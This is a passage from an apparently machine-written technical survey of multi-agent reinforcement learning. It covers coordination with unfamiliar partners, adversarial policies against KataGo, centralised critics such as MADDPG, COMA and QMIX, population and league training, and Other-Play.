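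Their results for Hanabi show that agents can play well with partners trained by the same method but badly with others. Hanabi is a cooperative card game, with a maximum score of 25, in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints. One reinforcement learning method, which rewards randomness during training, scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play between its own runs. It scored 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows a set of conventions used by human players. Its runs had evidently settled on conventions that were compatible with each other but not with those of other players.

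### Teammates that were easy to replace

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) report that independently trained agents coped well with a new teammate in a game where two drones chase moving targets and two observers help them see targets beyond their own range. With the simpler training method, each agent used PPO to learn its own policy over 3 million steps.

The researchers compared this with rotation training, which kept three policies for each agent, each trained with a different algorithm, and picked one at random each episode. Rotation training ran for 9 million steps so that each policy got about the same amount of training. At test time, they replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode with a policy trained by double deep Q-learning, an algorithm that neither method had used.

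The independent PPO agents averaged 125 points with their usual teammates and 129 with the new teammate. Agents trained with rotation averaged 153 and 175. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the independent agents had learned general coordination strategies, since neither method lost reward and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

The evidence for that second point is weak. The standard deviations with the new teammate were 154 and 180, larger than the averages for both methods. But a difference between averages can be statistically significant even when the spread is large. If these figures describe variation between independent episodes, a 45-point difference would be significant with about 110 episodes per method. Variation between training runs matters too, and the paper does not report how many runs there were. Rotation training may well be better in this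 game.

The first point, that the independent agents did not get worse, is more plausible because only one of four agents changed, and an observer that finds targets may be useful to almost any drone. The game may therefore have little need for shared conventions, which would make it more like gathering than laser tag.

LeRoy and Kolb suggest another explanation, that partners who keep changing during training prevent an agent from relying on one partner's habits. This non-stationarity is not enough on its own to make a policy general, because the laser tag agents also learned separately, alongside partners that kept changing, and they lost up to 71.7% of their reward with agents they had not trained with.

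### Opponents that search for weaknesses

An unfamiliar agent may never expose a policy's weaknesses, but an opponent can search for them. Researchers usually measure this vulnerability as exploitability, which is how much more than the game's minimax value a best response can earn against the policy. Littman's Q-learning soccer policies were highly exploitable and never beat the challengers trained against them. In large games, researchers cannot compute the exact best response, so they train an attacker, whose result is a lower bound on what a best response could earn.

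In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and searches through possible continuations before each move. KataGo's search size is its number of "visits", and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary in games against it. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but had no access to the network's weights.

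The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second adversary against the patched version, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. With 4,096 visits per move, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of its games to this second adversary. Even with 10 million visits per move, it lost 72% of 50 games.

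KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the ring's capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo. KataGo's superhuman results against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would do against this adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

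Such rings seem to be rare in self-play, so this weakness is partly due to unfamiliar states. KataGo's developers responded with something like state augmentation. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo using 32 visits won all 50 test games against the adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved versions. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

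*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of defending KataGo. The first was KataGo's continued training on hand-made positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer. Adversaries trained after each defence was in place beat all three systems.

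| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
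| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same research, the 65% win rate in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The nine-round defender had learned to beat every earlier attacker, but it did not learn the general lesson about rings that human amateurs pick up easily.

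The transformer also fails, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent has little reason to explore unusual positions when its opponent plays and reasons exactly as it does.

In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) similarly found that agents closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against opponents trained to exploit them. The size of this difference is only a rough estimate, because the researchers trained one exploiter per defence.

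### Games with mixed motives

In many games, the players' interests only partly overlap, so an agent may need to cooperate with some strangers and protect itself from others. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, which tests whether agents can do this. Developers train a group of agents in a game without access to the agents that will later be the strangers. The test then mixes the two groups and scores the trained agents by their average return.

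*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) distinguishes "resident" tests, in which the trained agents outnumber the strangers, from "visitor" tests, in which the strangers are in the majority. The map and rules stay the same as in training, so the difficulty comes from the strangers. As with joint-policy correlation, though, a low score could result from either unfamiliar states or clashing conventions. The strangers could also have exploited the trained agents.

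Trivedi, Khan and colleagues describe a 2023 competition based on these tests in *Melting Pot Contest*. Twenty-three teams entered, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to individual games, so its score did not come from a general ability to learn cooperation.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed what the scores measured. They labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it seemed to require, then used a statistical model to infer each entry's abilities from its results. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries appeared better at cooperating. These conclusions depend on the labels, which the researchers say need improvement.

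The scoring rule may be part of the problem, because it counts only the trained agents' returns. An agent that exploits generous strangers can therefore score as well as one that cooperates with them. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a later contest that tested whether language-model agents could find opportunities for mutual gain with a variety of partners.

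### New partners that have stopped learning

In almost all of these tests, the agent meets partners or opponents that are new to it but no longer learning. Lanctot and colleagues paired finished policies, and Melting Pot uses pre-programmed agents. More recently, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests each agent for ten episodes with each of 12 held-out partners. The agent's induced environment is new in such a test, but it does not change during the test. The test therefore measures how well a policy transfers to a different partner, not how well it copes with a partner that keeps changing.

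A partner that is still learning could make the result better or worse. In the version of the button game with one bulb per button, suppose Alice and Bob have learned opposite codes. If neither keeps learning, they lose 10 points every round. If only Alice keeps learning, she can discover that swapping her buttons earns 10 points instead. If both swap codes after every failure, they will never match. If each swaps with probability one half, they take two attempts on average to agree. All four cases start with the same two policies, so a test with frozen partners would give the same result for each.

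OvercookedV2's test-time layouts come closer to this situation, because both agents can change their signals during an episode. But each agent changes them by a fixed rule, and nothing it learns about a partner carries over to the next episode.

The Go experiments are the clearest test of a fixed policy against an opponent that keeps learning. The improved version of KataGo was safe from the old adversary only until that adversary resumed training. Even the nine-round defence trained only one side at a time, and the final defender could not learn from its losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker learns, but did not test one.

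## Does sharing information in training, or slowing the updates, remove the instability?

Agents that train in a simulator can learn from more information than they will have later. The designer can record what every agent observes and does and use all of it in training, as long as each finished policy needs only its own agent's observations. This arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, became the dominant approach for cooperative agents. It works in five steps:

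1. The agents play an episode, and each policy chooses actions from its own agent's observations.
2. The training program stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards, plus the full state if the simulator provides it.
3. A critic, a network that estimates value, learns from this shared record. Its inputs include every agent's action.
4. The critic's estimates determine how each policy changes.
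5. After training, the designer discards the critic and keeps the policies.

### What a shared critic fixes

An independent learner faces the induced transition function T₁(s′ | s, a), which averages over the partner's policy and changes with it. A shared critic takes both the learner's action a and the partner's action b as inputs, so it works with T(s′ | s, a, b), which is set by the environment and does not depend on the partner's policy. Old experience also stays useful for longer, because a record of what followed a and b remains accurate after the partner changes.

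This covers only a single step. To estimate a return, the critic also has to allow for what the agents will do afterwards, so its target is

r + γQ(s′, a′, b′), with a′ and b′ chosen by the current policies.

Suppose two agents play the matching game 100 times without discounting, and the first always plays A. If its partner plays A 90% of the time, matching on A in the first round is worth 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1. If the partner's rate drifts to 40%, the value falls to 1 + 99 × 0.4 = 40.6. In the last round, a match is worth 1 whatever the partner's policy. The drift therefore changes only the estimate of future rewards, and the change grows with the horizon. The claim by Papoudakis and colleagues that agents trained with such critics perceive the environment as stationary is true only of the immediate result of a joint action.

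### From a shared critic to separate policies

Lowe and colleagues built their 2017 method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), on this idea. Each agent has its own critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x contains all the observations, so the agents can have different or even opposed rewards. Each policy μᵢ outputs one definite action, and training shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

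∇J = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) ].

The second gradient is with respect to agent i's own action, and the other agents' actions come from stored experience. The critic's target uses next actions from slowly updated copies of all the policies, so the target still moves, but more gradually.

In the speaker and listener task, MADDPG reached the target in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for the best method without shared information. In a chase game, MADDPG predators touched prey trained with the single-agent version of the algorithm 16.1 times per episode. When the predators were trained with the single-agent version and the prey with MADDPG, the predators touched the prey 10.3 times per episode.

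A shared critic does not by itself show which agent earned a shared reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed this with COMA, which compares an agent's action with the alternatives while holding its teammates' actions fixed. If the agent chose a and its teammates chose b, the advantage of a is

A(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − Σ π(a′ | o) · Q(s, a′, b), summed over a′,

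where o is what the agent has observed. The sum is called a counterfactual baseline.

In the climbing game, the baseline stops the row agent from getting credit or blame for its partner's choice of column. Suppose the row agent picks each row with equal probability and the column agent has just picked column 1, where the rewards are 11, −30 and 0. The baseline is their average, −6.3, so row 1 has an advantage of 17.3. If the column agent had picked column 3, where the rewards are 0, 6 and 5, the baseline would be 3.7 and row 1 would have an advantage of −3.7.

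Averaged over a random partner's actions, though, row 1 has an advantage of −2.9 and row 3 has one of 5.1, so COMA still pushes the agent towards the safe third row. The baseline reduces noise, but Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

They tested COMA on small StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs per method. The table gives average win rates at the end of training.

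| Battle | Best independent critic | Shared critic, no counterfactual baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 67% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 65% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27% | 36% | 47% |

The middle column is for a critic that estimates only the value of the state. Sharing the critic produced most of the gain with three marines, but in the other battles COMA's additions contributed at least as much as sharing did.

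The paper also proves that, under several assumptions, COMA converges to a local optimum of the team's return. A team with one reward and one critic is, in effect, a single learner whose policy is split among the agents. But convergence to a local optimum doesn't guarantee the best outcome, since the joint action worth 7 in the climbing game is also a local optimum.

Value factorisation uses the shared information without a separate policy network. Each agent has a value function Qₐ that depends only on its own observations and action, and training combines these into an estimate Q_tot for the whole team. An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), simply added them up. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a mixing network that must satisfy

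∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent.

The mixing network combines the agents' values so that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. The team therefore gets its best estimated joint action when each agent maximises its own Qₐ. With five agents and ten actions each, this takes 50 evaluations instead of 100,000. The full state determines the network's weights during training, and the agents do not need the network afterwards.

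QMIX's richer mixing lets it solve a two-step game that VDN fails to solve. One agent first chooses which of two games both agents will play. Game 1 always gives a reward of 7. Game 2 gives 8 if both agents pick B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN adds together a separate value for each agent, and the best fit it can get this way estimates the reward of 8 at only 6.5, so it chose Game 1. QMIX learned the correct value and received 8.

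But QMIX cannot represent the climbing game. Row 1 earns more than row 3 when the partner picks column 1, so the constraint requires row 1 to do at least as well as row 3 in column 3, where row 1 earns 0 and row 3 earns 5. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops the constraint. Its hypothesis is that learning will still reach consistent values if the agents mostly take the actions they currently rate best.

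In six StarCraft II battles, QMIX did best overall. Independent Q-learners never learned to win consistently, and Rashid and colleagues attribute the learners' unstable training to non-stationarity.

### Independent learners catch up

That explanation became harder to defend when a different independent learner did well in the same kind of battle. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained agents with independent PPO, in which each critic uses only one agent's observations. The agents won 80% of their games on a hard map called Corridor, while the published win rate for multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which uses a shared critic, was 0%.

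Much of that gap came from implementation. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tuned both versions and got nearly equal results on Corridor. Over 23 StarCraft maps, their best version of MAPPO finished within four percentage points of independent PPO on all but one, the battle of 27 marines against 30. Sharing also helped more in Hanabi as the number of players grew.

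| Task | Shared critic | Independent critics |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, Corridor | 100% | 98.4% |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 marines | 93.8% | 69.5% |
| Hanabi, 2 players | 23.89 | 24.00 |
| Hanabi, 3 players | 23.77 | 23.25 |
| Hanabi, 4 players | 23.57 | 22.52 |
| Hanabi, 5 players | 23.04 | 20.75 |

The "independent" agents in both studies used the same network weights for their policies and critics, so they pooled their experience and changed together. The results show that a critic often doesn't need the other agents' information, but they don't show that agents would do as well if they shared nothing in training.

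Extra information in training can fail to help because it can make learning noisier. According to *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a shared critic has less bias in its value estimates but adds variance to the policy updates.

The matching game shows both effects. While the partner plays A 90% of the time, an independent critic gives A a steady value of 0.9. A shared critic gives it 1 or 0 depending on the partner's action, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. After the partner drifts to playing A 40% of the time, the independent critic's value stays at 0.9 until it relearns. The shared critic's two values are still correct, and their average drops to 0.4 as soon as the partner changes.

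*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that state-based critics have some bias, and that the variance of the policy gradient rises sharply with more agents. Independent critics also scale badly, because their targets get noisier. Neither analysis supports the stronger claim that shared critics add variance without changing bias.

In comparisons from 2026, no training method was consistently best. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, both versions of PPO did well in most scenarios, and the independent version did better in three. QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several scenarios. *Coordination Matters* (2026) found that no training method was best on every measure. Methods with shared critics often had among the highest returns but did not always have the fewest conflicts between agents.

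*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) covers mixed-motive games. Shared training helped where agents had to coordinate or prevent free-riding, while independent learning did as well or better where agents benefited from sustained reciprocity. The paper suggests that shared training disrupts reciprocal strategies that independent agents discover gradually, but this is an interpretation of the scores, and the paper did not isolate the effect.

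*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compared centralized and independent learning without neural networks. Two predators chased two prey on a grid, and each learner stored its values in a table. Both predators and prey performed worse with central Q-learning, which used one table for a team's joint actions, than with independent Q-learning. The centrally trained predators also coordinated no better.

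This was partly because of how the agents used the table. Each averaged over everything its partner might do, much like the joint action learners in the climbing game. When both predators took the best joint action, they caught faster prey 42% sooner on the small grid with unlimited stamina. This did not help in any setting on the larger grid, because the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action. There, a default rule for breaking ties determined which method performed better. One predator could also catch prey alone, so the task did not require teamwork.

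### Limiting and ordering the updates

PPO may owe its success to how it limits each policy change. Let ρ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min{ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A },

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability passes 0.6.

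When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, performance was poor on all six maps they tested. Policy clipping was essential, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for its absence. They suspect that clipping suppresses updates that would be disastrous in a changing environment. The experiment supports clipping, but it measured win rates, not how much the induced environments changed.

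Even if each agent's policy changes only slightly, the team's joint behavior can change much more. If ten agents each shift 1% of their probability to other actions, up to 9.6% of joint actions can change. In *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) bound how much a policy change in one group can affect the return of all the other agents. The bound rises with the size of the change, the number of agents in the group and 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes the bound 100 times larger for the same policy change. Returns can grow only tenfold, so the bound becomes ten times larger relative to the return.

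Updating in turn deals with a different problem, that two sensible changes can cancel out. Suppose one agent in the matching game plays A and the other plays B. If both switch to match the other, they still earn 0. If one switches first and the other takes this into account, they earn 1. For any two updates, the change in the team's return J splits exactly into two parts:

J(new₁, new₂) − J(old₁, old₂) = [J(new₁, old₂) − J(old₁, old₂)] + [J(new₁, new₂) − J(new₁, old₂)].

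If neither bracketed term is negative, the team's return cannot fall. HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) uses this ordering, so each agent evaluates its change given the changes its teammates have just made. It also uses a trust region, which limits how far each policy may move in one update. HAPPO replaces the trust region with PPO's clipping.

The guarantee of steady improvement requires accurate estimates of each bracket, which neural networks trained on samples do not provide. Clipping also gives up part of the formal guarantee in exchange for speed. Even with exact estimates, agents that have reached the joint action worth 7 in the climbing game will stay there, because they can reach 11 only if both change their actions at the same time. The argument also applies only when agents share a return, which is why taking turns does not stop the players in the xy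 game from circling.

### Learning at different speeds

Agents can also reduce the instability by learning at different rates. COMA's convergence proof relies on different rates, requiring the policies to change much more slowly than the critic so that the critic can keep up with its moving target.

The same reasoning applies to partners. If a partner's policy drifts by 0.1 percentage points per round, the estimate of a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 trails the true value by about 0.01, provided the learner keeps trying the action. If the partner moves ten times as fast, the estimate trails by about 0.1. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) describes multi-timescale learning rules as a way for teammates without central training to track such changes better.

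Unequal learning speeds do not help in every game. In the xy game, the growth of the players' spiral depends only on the product of their step sizes. If one player uses 0.1 and the other 0.001, the spiral grows as fast as if both used 0.01, although it is stretched into an oval. Slower updates delay the instability in this game, but they also delay useful learning.

### Detecting an abrupt change

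An agent could learn normally until it detects a sudden change, then adapt quickly. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested the detection step. Their detector averages the return over the last eight episodes, tracks how much this average fluctuates, and uses a statistical test to compare recent values with slightly older ones.

They ran it while MADDPG trained a speaker and a listener for 40,000 episodes. Halfway through, they changed either the landmarks' colours or the landmark that earned the reward. Each result is an average over three runs.

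| Change | Detector | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Full | 251 | 10.7 |
| Reward | Smoothed return only | 104 | 298.3 |
| Colours | Full | 262 | 8.3 |
| Colours | Smoothed return only | 52 | 300.3 |

The simpler detector's short delays are little evidence that it detected the change. It gave about 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes on average, so it would soon have gone off after the change by chance. The full detector gave a false alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so a delay of 250 episodes is much better than chance. When applied directly to the raw returns, the test detected each kind of change in only one of three runs.

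The experiment provides less evidence about co-players because the task changed, not another agent's policy. Gradual drift would also produce a weaker signal than these abrupt changes. The agents did not respond to alarms, which the researchers leave to future work. At 25 steps per episode, a delay of 250 episodes is 6,250 steps, and a partner that keeps learning could have changed again by then.

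Theoretical work ties the learner's updates more closely to changes in other agents. Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm for opponents that occasionally switch policy. It restarts learning when the opponent may have switched, and each restart can use a different rate of adaptation. Its regret guarantee therefore includes the reward lost while relearning, but it covers only games with small tables of states and actions. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) studies how to adjust a policy that is locally optimal for another agent's old behaviour when a parameter of that behaviour changes.

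### New partners after training

A method can make training stable and still produce a policy that fails with teammates it did not train with. In the button game with one bulb per button, for example, a team that follows the exact gradient of its own return will settle on whichever code its starting weights favour, and another team may settle on the opposite code. Shared critics, trust regions and turn-taking all still train policies to get a high return with their current teammates.

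Most of the evidence for these methods comes from testing agents with the teammates they trained with. This is true of all the StarCraft and Hanabi scores above, and the earlier Hanabi tests with unfamiliar bots showed how poorly such scores can predict play with new partners. Lowe and colleagues warned that, even with their shared critic, agents can overfit to their competitors and fail when those competitors change strategy. They trained several policies per agent to counter this.

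In LeRoy and Kolb's drone experiment, independent PPO agents coped well with a new teammate, but no agents with a shared critic were tested for comparison. The experiment did include PPO agents that shared one policy among the drones and another among the observers. These agents averaged −4 points with their usual teammates and 6 with the new one. LeRoy and Kolb attribute these results partly to habits that work only with particular teammates, but the agents had never learned the task, so their scores can't be used to judge transfer. A fair test would train teams with shared and independent critics to the same level and then swap members between separate runs.

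An agent could also keep learning after it meets a stranger, but it would have to do so without the shared information. MADDPG's critic needs the other agents' observations and policies. Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can replace the true policies with models learned from experience and still succeed as often in the speaker and listener task. But training those models requires a record of what the other agent observed each time it acted, which a stranger may not provide.

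## Does training with many partners, past opponents or environments produce policies that carry over?

A designer can change who an agent trains with as well as how it learns. A policy that has to earn a high average reward with many co-players cannot rely on the habits of one of them, because behavior that suits only that co-player loses reward with the others.

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the matching game, and half of its possible partners always play A while the other half always play B. An agent trained only with the first kind learns to play A every time, which earns 10 with those partners and 0 with the others. An agent that trains with both kinds and can remember the previous round can guess in the first round and then copy its partner, which earns 9.5 on average. If the game lasts only one round, training with both kinds cannot raise the average above 0.5, because the agent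 cannot tell which kind of partner it has before it plays. Variety therefore helps when some policy works with every partner, or when the agent can tell partners apart early enough to adjust.

### Training against a growing set of opponents

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, has each player respond to everything its opponent has done so far, and not only to its latest policy. Lanctot and colleagues generalised the idea to large games in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is a newly trained policy that approximates a best response. The method works in five steps:

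1. Each player starts with a small set of policies, such as a single policy that acts at random.
2. The program plays all combinations of these policies and records the average rewards in a payoff table.
3. A rule called a meta-strategy solver uses the table to give each policy a probability.
4. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning. In every episode, its opponent is a frozen policy drawn with those probabilities.
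5. The new policies join the sets, and the process repeats from step 2.

The opponents in step 4 are frozen and their probabilities stay fixed, so the induced environment does not change while the new policy trains.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win earns 1 and a loss −1, and both players start with a set that contains only rock. In the first round, the best response to rock is paper, so each set becomes rock and paper. In the second round, fictitious play weights all past policies equally, so the opponent plays rock and paper half the time each. Against this mixture, paper earns 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the new policy is paper again. A solver that computes the equilibrium of the payoff table instead puts all the weight on paper, because paper beats rock. The best response is then scissors, and each set contains all three moves after two rounds.

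Different choices of probabilities turn PSRO into several older methods.

| Method | Opponent during training | New policies in rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | The opponent's current policy, which is still learning | No frozen opponents |
| Iterated best response | The latest finished policy | Paper, scissors (then rock again) |
| Fictitious play | All finished policies, equally often | Paper, paper |
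| Double oracle | The equilibrium mixture of finished policies | Paper, scissors |

Fictitious play adds scissors in the third or fourth round, depending on how it breaks a tie. Double oracle adds it sooner, but its mixture after one round is pure paper, which is as easy to beat as pure rock. The mixture remains exploitable until the set contains all three strategies. Lanctot and colleagues point out that double oracle may have to list every strategy in the worst case, and a large game has far too many to list.

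The PSRO paper also argues that a policy trained only against equilibrium mixtures never meets situations that those mixtures avoid. As a compromise, it gives every past policy a minimum probability. In a small poker game, PSRO's agents became hard to exploit sooner than agents trained with a neural network version of fictitious play, but the fictitious play agents were less exploitable by the end. PSRO's agents won more against a fixed set of weaker bots, so the better method depends on whether the designer wants agents that are hard to exploit or agents that win more against weaker opponents.

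The payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players, so four players with 20 policies each require a table of 160,000 entries. The mixture training that reduced losses in laser tag was a parallel version of PSRO that doesn't need the full table and trains a fixed number of levels at once. On the largest map, the loss with unfamiliar partners was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten, so going beyond five levels helped little.

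### Why an equilibrium protects against strangers in some games only

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the minimax value on average against any opponent, including one not seen in training. Such a game can have several equilibria, but their policies are interchangeable. If player 1 uses its policy from one equilibrium and player 2 uses its policy from another, player 1's policy guarantees it at least the minimax value and player 2's policy limits it to at most that value, so player 1 earns exactly the minimax value on average. Two agents from separate training runs can therefore play each other without either doing worse on average than against its own training partner, as long as both runs reached an equilibrium.

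Cooperative games have no such guarantee. In the matching game, always playing A and always playing B are both equilibrium policies, but an agent that plays A earns 0 with one that plays B. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, add that self-play stops producing new experience in these games. An opponent in a zero-sum game gains by finding a weakness, so it keeps presenting new problems, but once two partners have settled on A, neither gains by trying B. The guarantee in zero-sum games holds even when there are many equilibria, because they are interchangeable, although Jha, Carvalho and colleagues attribute self-play's success there to a single mixed equilibrium.

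### Leagues

DeepMind's AlphaStar used an elaborate version of fictitious play in 2019 for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build economies and command hundreds of units. Many of its strategies beat one another in cycles, so an agent that trains only against its current self can lose the ability to beat older strategies. Training began with imitation of human experts, as *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes, and continued in a "league" of three kinds of agent:

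- Main agents play against themselves and all past players in the league, and try to beat everyone.
- Main exploiters play against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against all past players and look for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

According to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), AlphaStar's agents periodically added frozen copies of themselves to the league, and an exploiter could then return to the version trained on human games. DeepMind (2019) compared the exploiters to a friend who practises one strategy to expose a player's flaws rather than to beat everyone. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. OpenAI Five used a simpler form of league training,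 playing against its own older versions.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent in a league. The agent plays against a fixed number of strong league members, past versions of itself and hand-written players with known flaws. Its network also takes the history of the current session as input, so the agent can detect and exploit an opponent's flaws.

More variety doesn't always make a stronger agent, though. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for Exploding Kittens, a short card game with a lot of luck. Before league self-play, an agent that had copied six different teachers (five learning algorithms and a rule-based bot) was weaker than the best of them. After league self-play, agents that had copied six versions of one algorithm beat agents that had copied the six different teachers. The winner also depended on the scoring rule. Counting total games won favoured agents that beat weak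 opponents by wide margins, while counting opponents beaten favoured agents that narrowly beat everyone.

League training also leaves large weaknesses in policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze the best agent from a league in a two-player fighting game and used PPO to train an exploiter against it. The exploiter won about 94% of the time, although the paper concludes that leagues and PSRO can make policies more robust than the single-player policy they started from. In competitive Pokémon, *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained exploiters against the strongest agent in each of four settings, and after 3 million steps they won about 100% of their games. The agents they beat are evidently far from equilibrium. Fictitious play's convergence proof assumes exact best responses and does not cover a finite set of approximate ones.

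### Removing arbitrary conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts from a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 in training, but two agents from separate runs will match only about one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is a much better choice with a stranger because it is the only one with a unique payoff.

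Other-Play finds that lever by changing what the agent maximises. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. The objective is

the average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the expected return and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now meets partners that have turned "lever 3" into any of the nine, so it earns 1/9. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, and choosing it earns 0.9.

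A varied population of self-play partners would not lead to this solution, because none of them pulls the 0.9 lever and an agent trained with them earns nothing by choosing it. Hu and colleagues tried population training in the hint-based card game Hanabi, and it did not produce agents that played well with unfamiliar partners. Other-Play did much better. They trained 12 agents for each method, using four network designs, and relabelled the card colours. In two of the methods, agents also had to predict whether each card was playable.

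| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, presumably because it ties the agent's behaviour to facts about the cards. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points with the best agent trained with both methods and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. The group was small and non-expert, and the comparison does not show how much Other-Play contributed, because the best agent was also trained with card prediction.

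Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One agent in the Hanabi experiment used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours leaves that rule unchanged, and another run could use the same hints for a different card. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that Other-Play is not optimal in general because it can leave several incompatible solutions tied for best. They add a tie-breaking rule that fixes this in their formal problem. But agents would then have to agree on an arbitrary rule, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid, so Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal problem fails to capture the real aim.

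### Partners at different stages of learning

Fictitious Co-Play instead prepares an agent to adapt to whatever its partner does. To do this, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, first trained 32 agents by self-play in Overcooked, each from a different random seed, and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to do well with them.

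Partners trained from different seeds learn different conventions, and saved versions of each partner differ in skill. Freezing the partners matters because a partner that is still learning might adapt to the new agent, rather than the new agent adapting to it. In population training, all agents learn together and tend to become alike.

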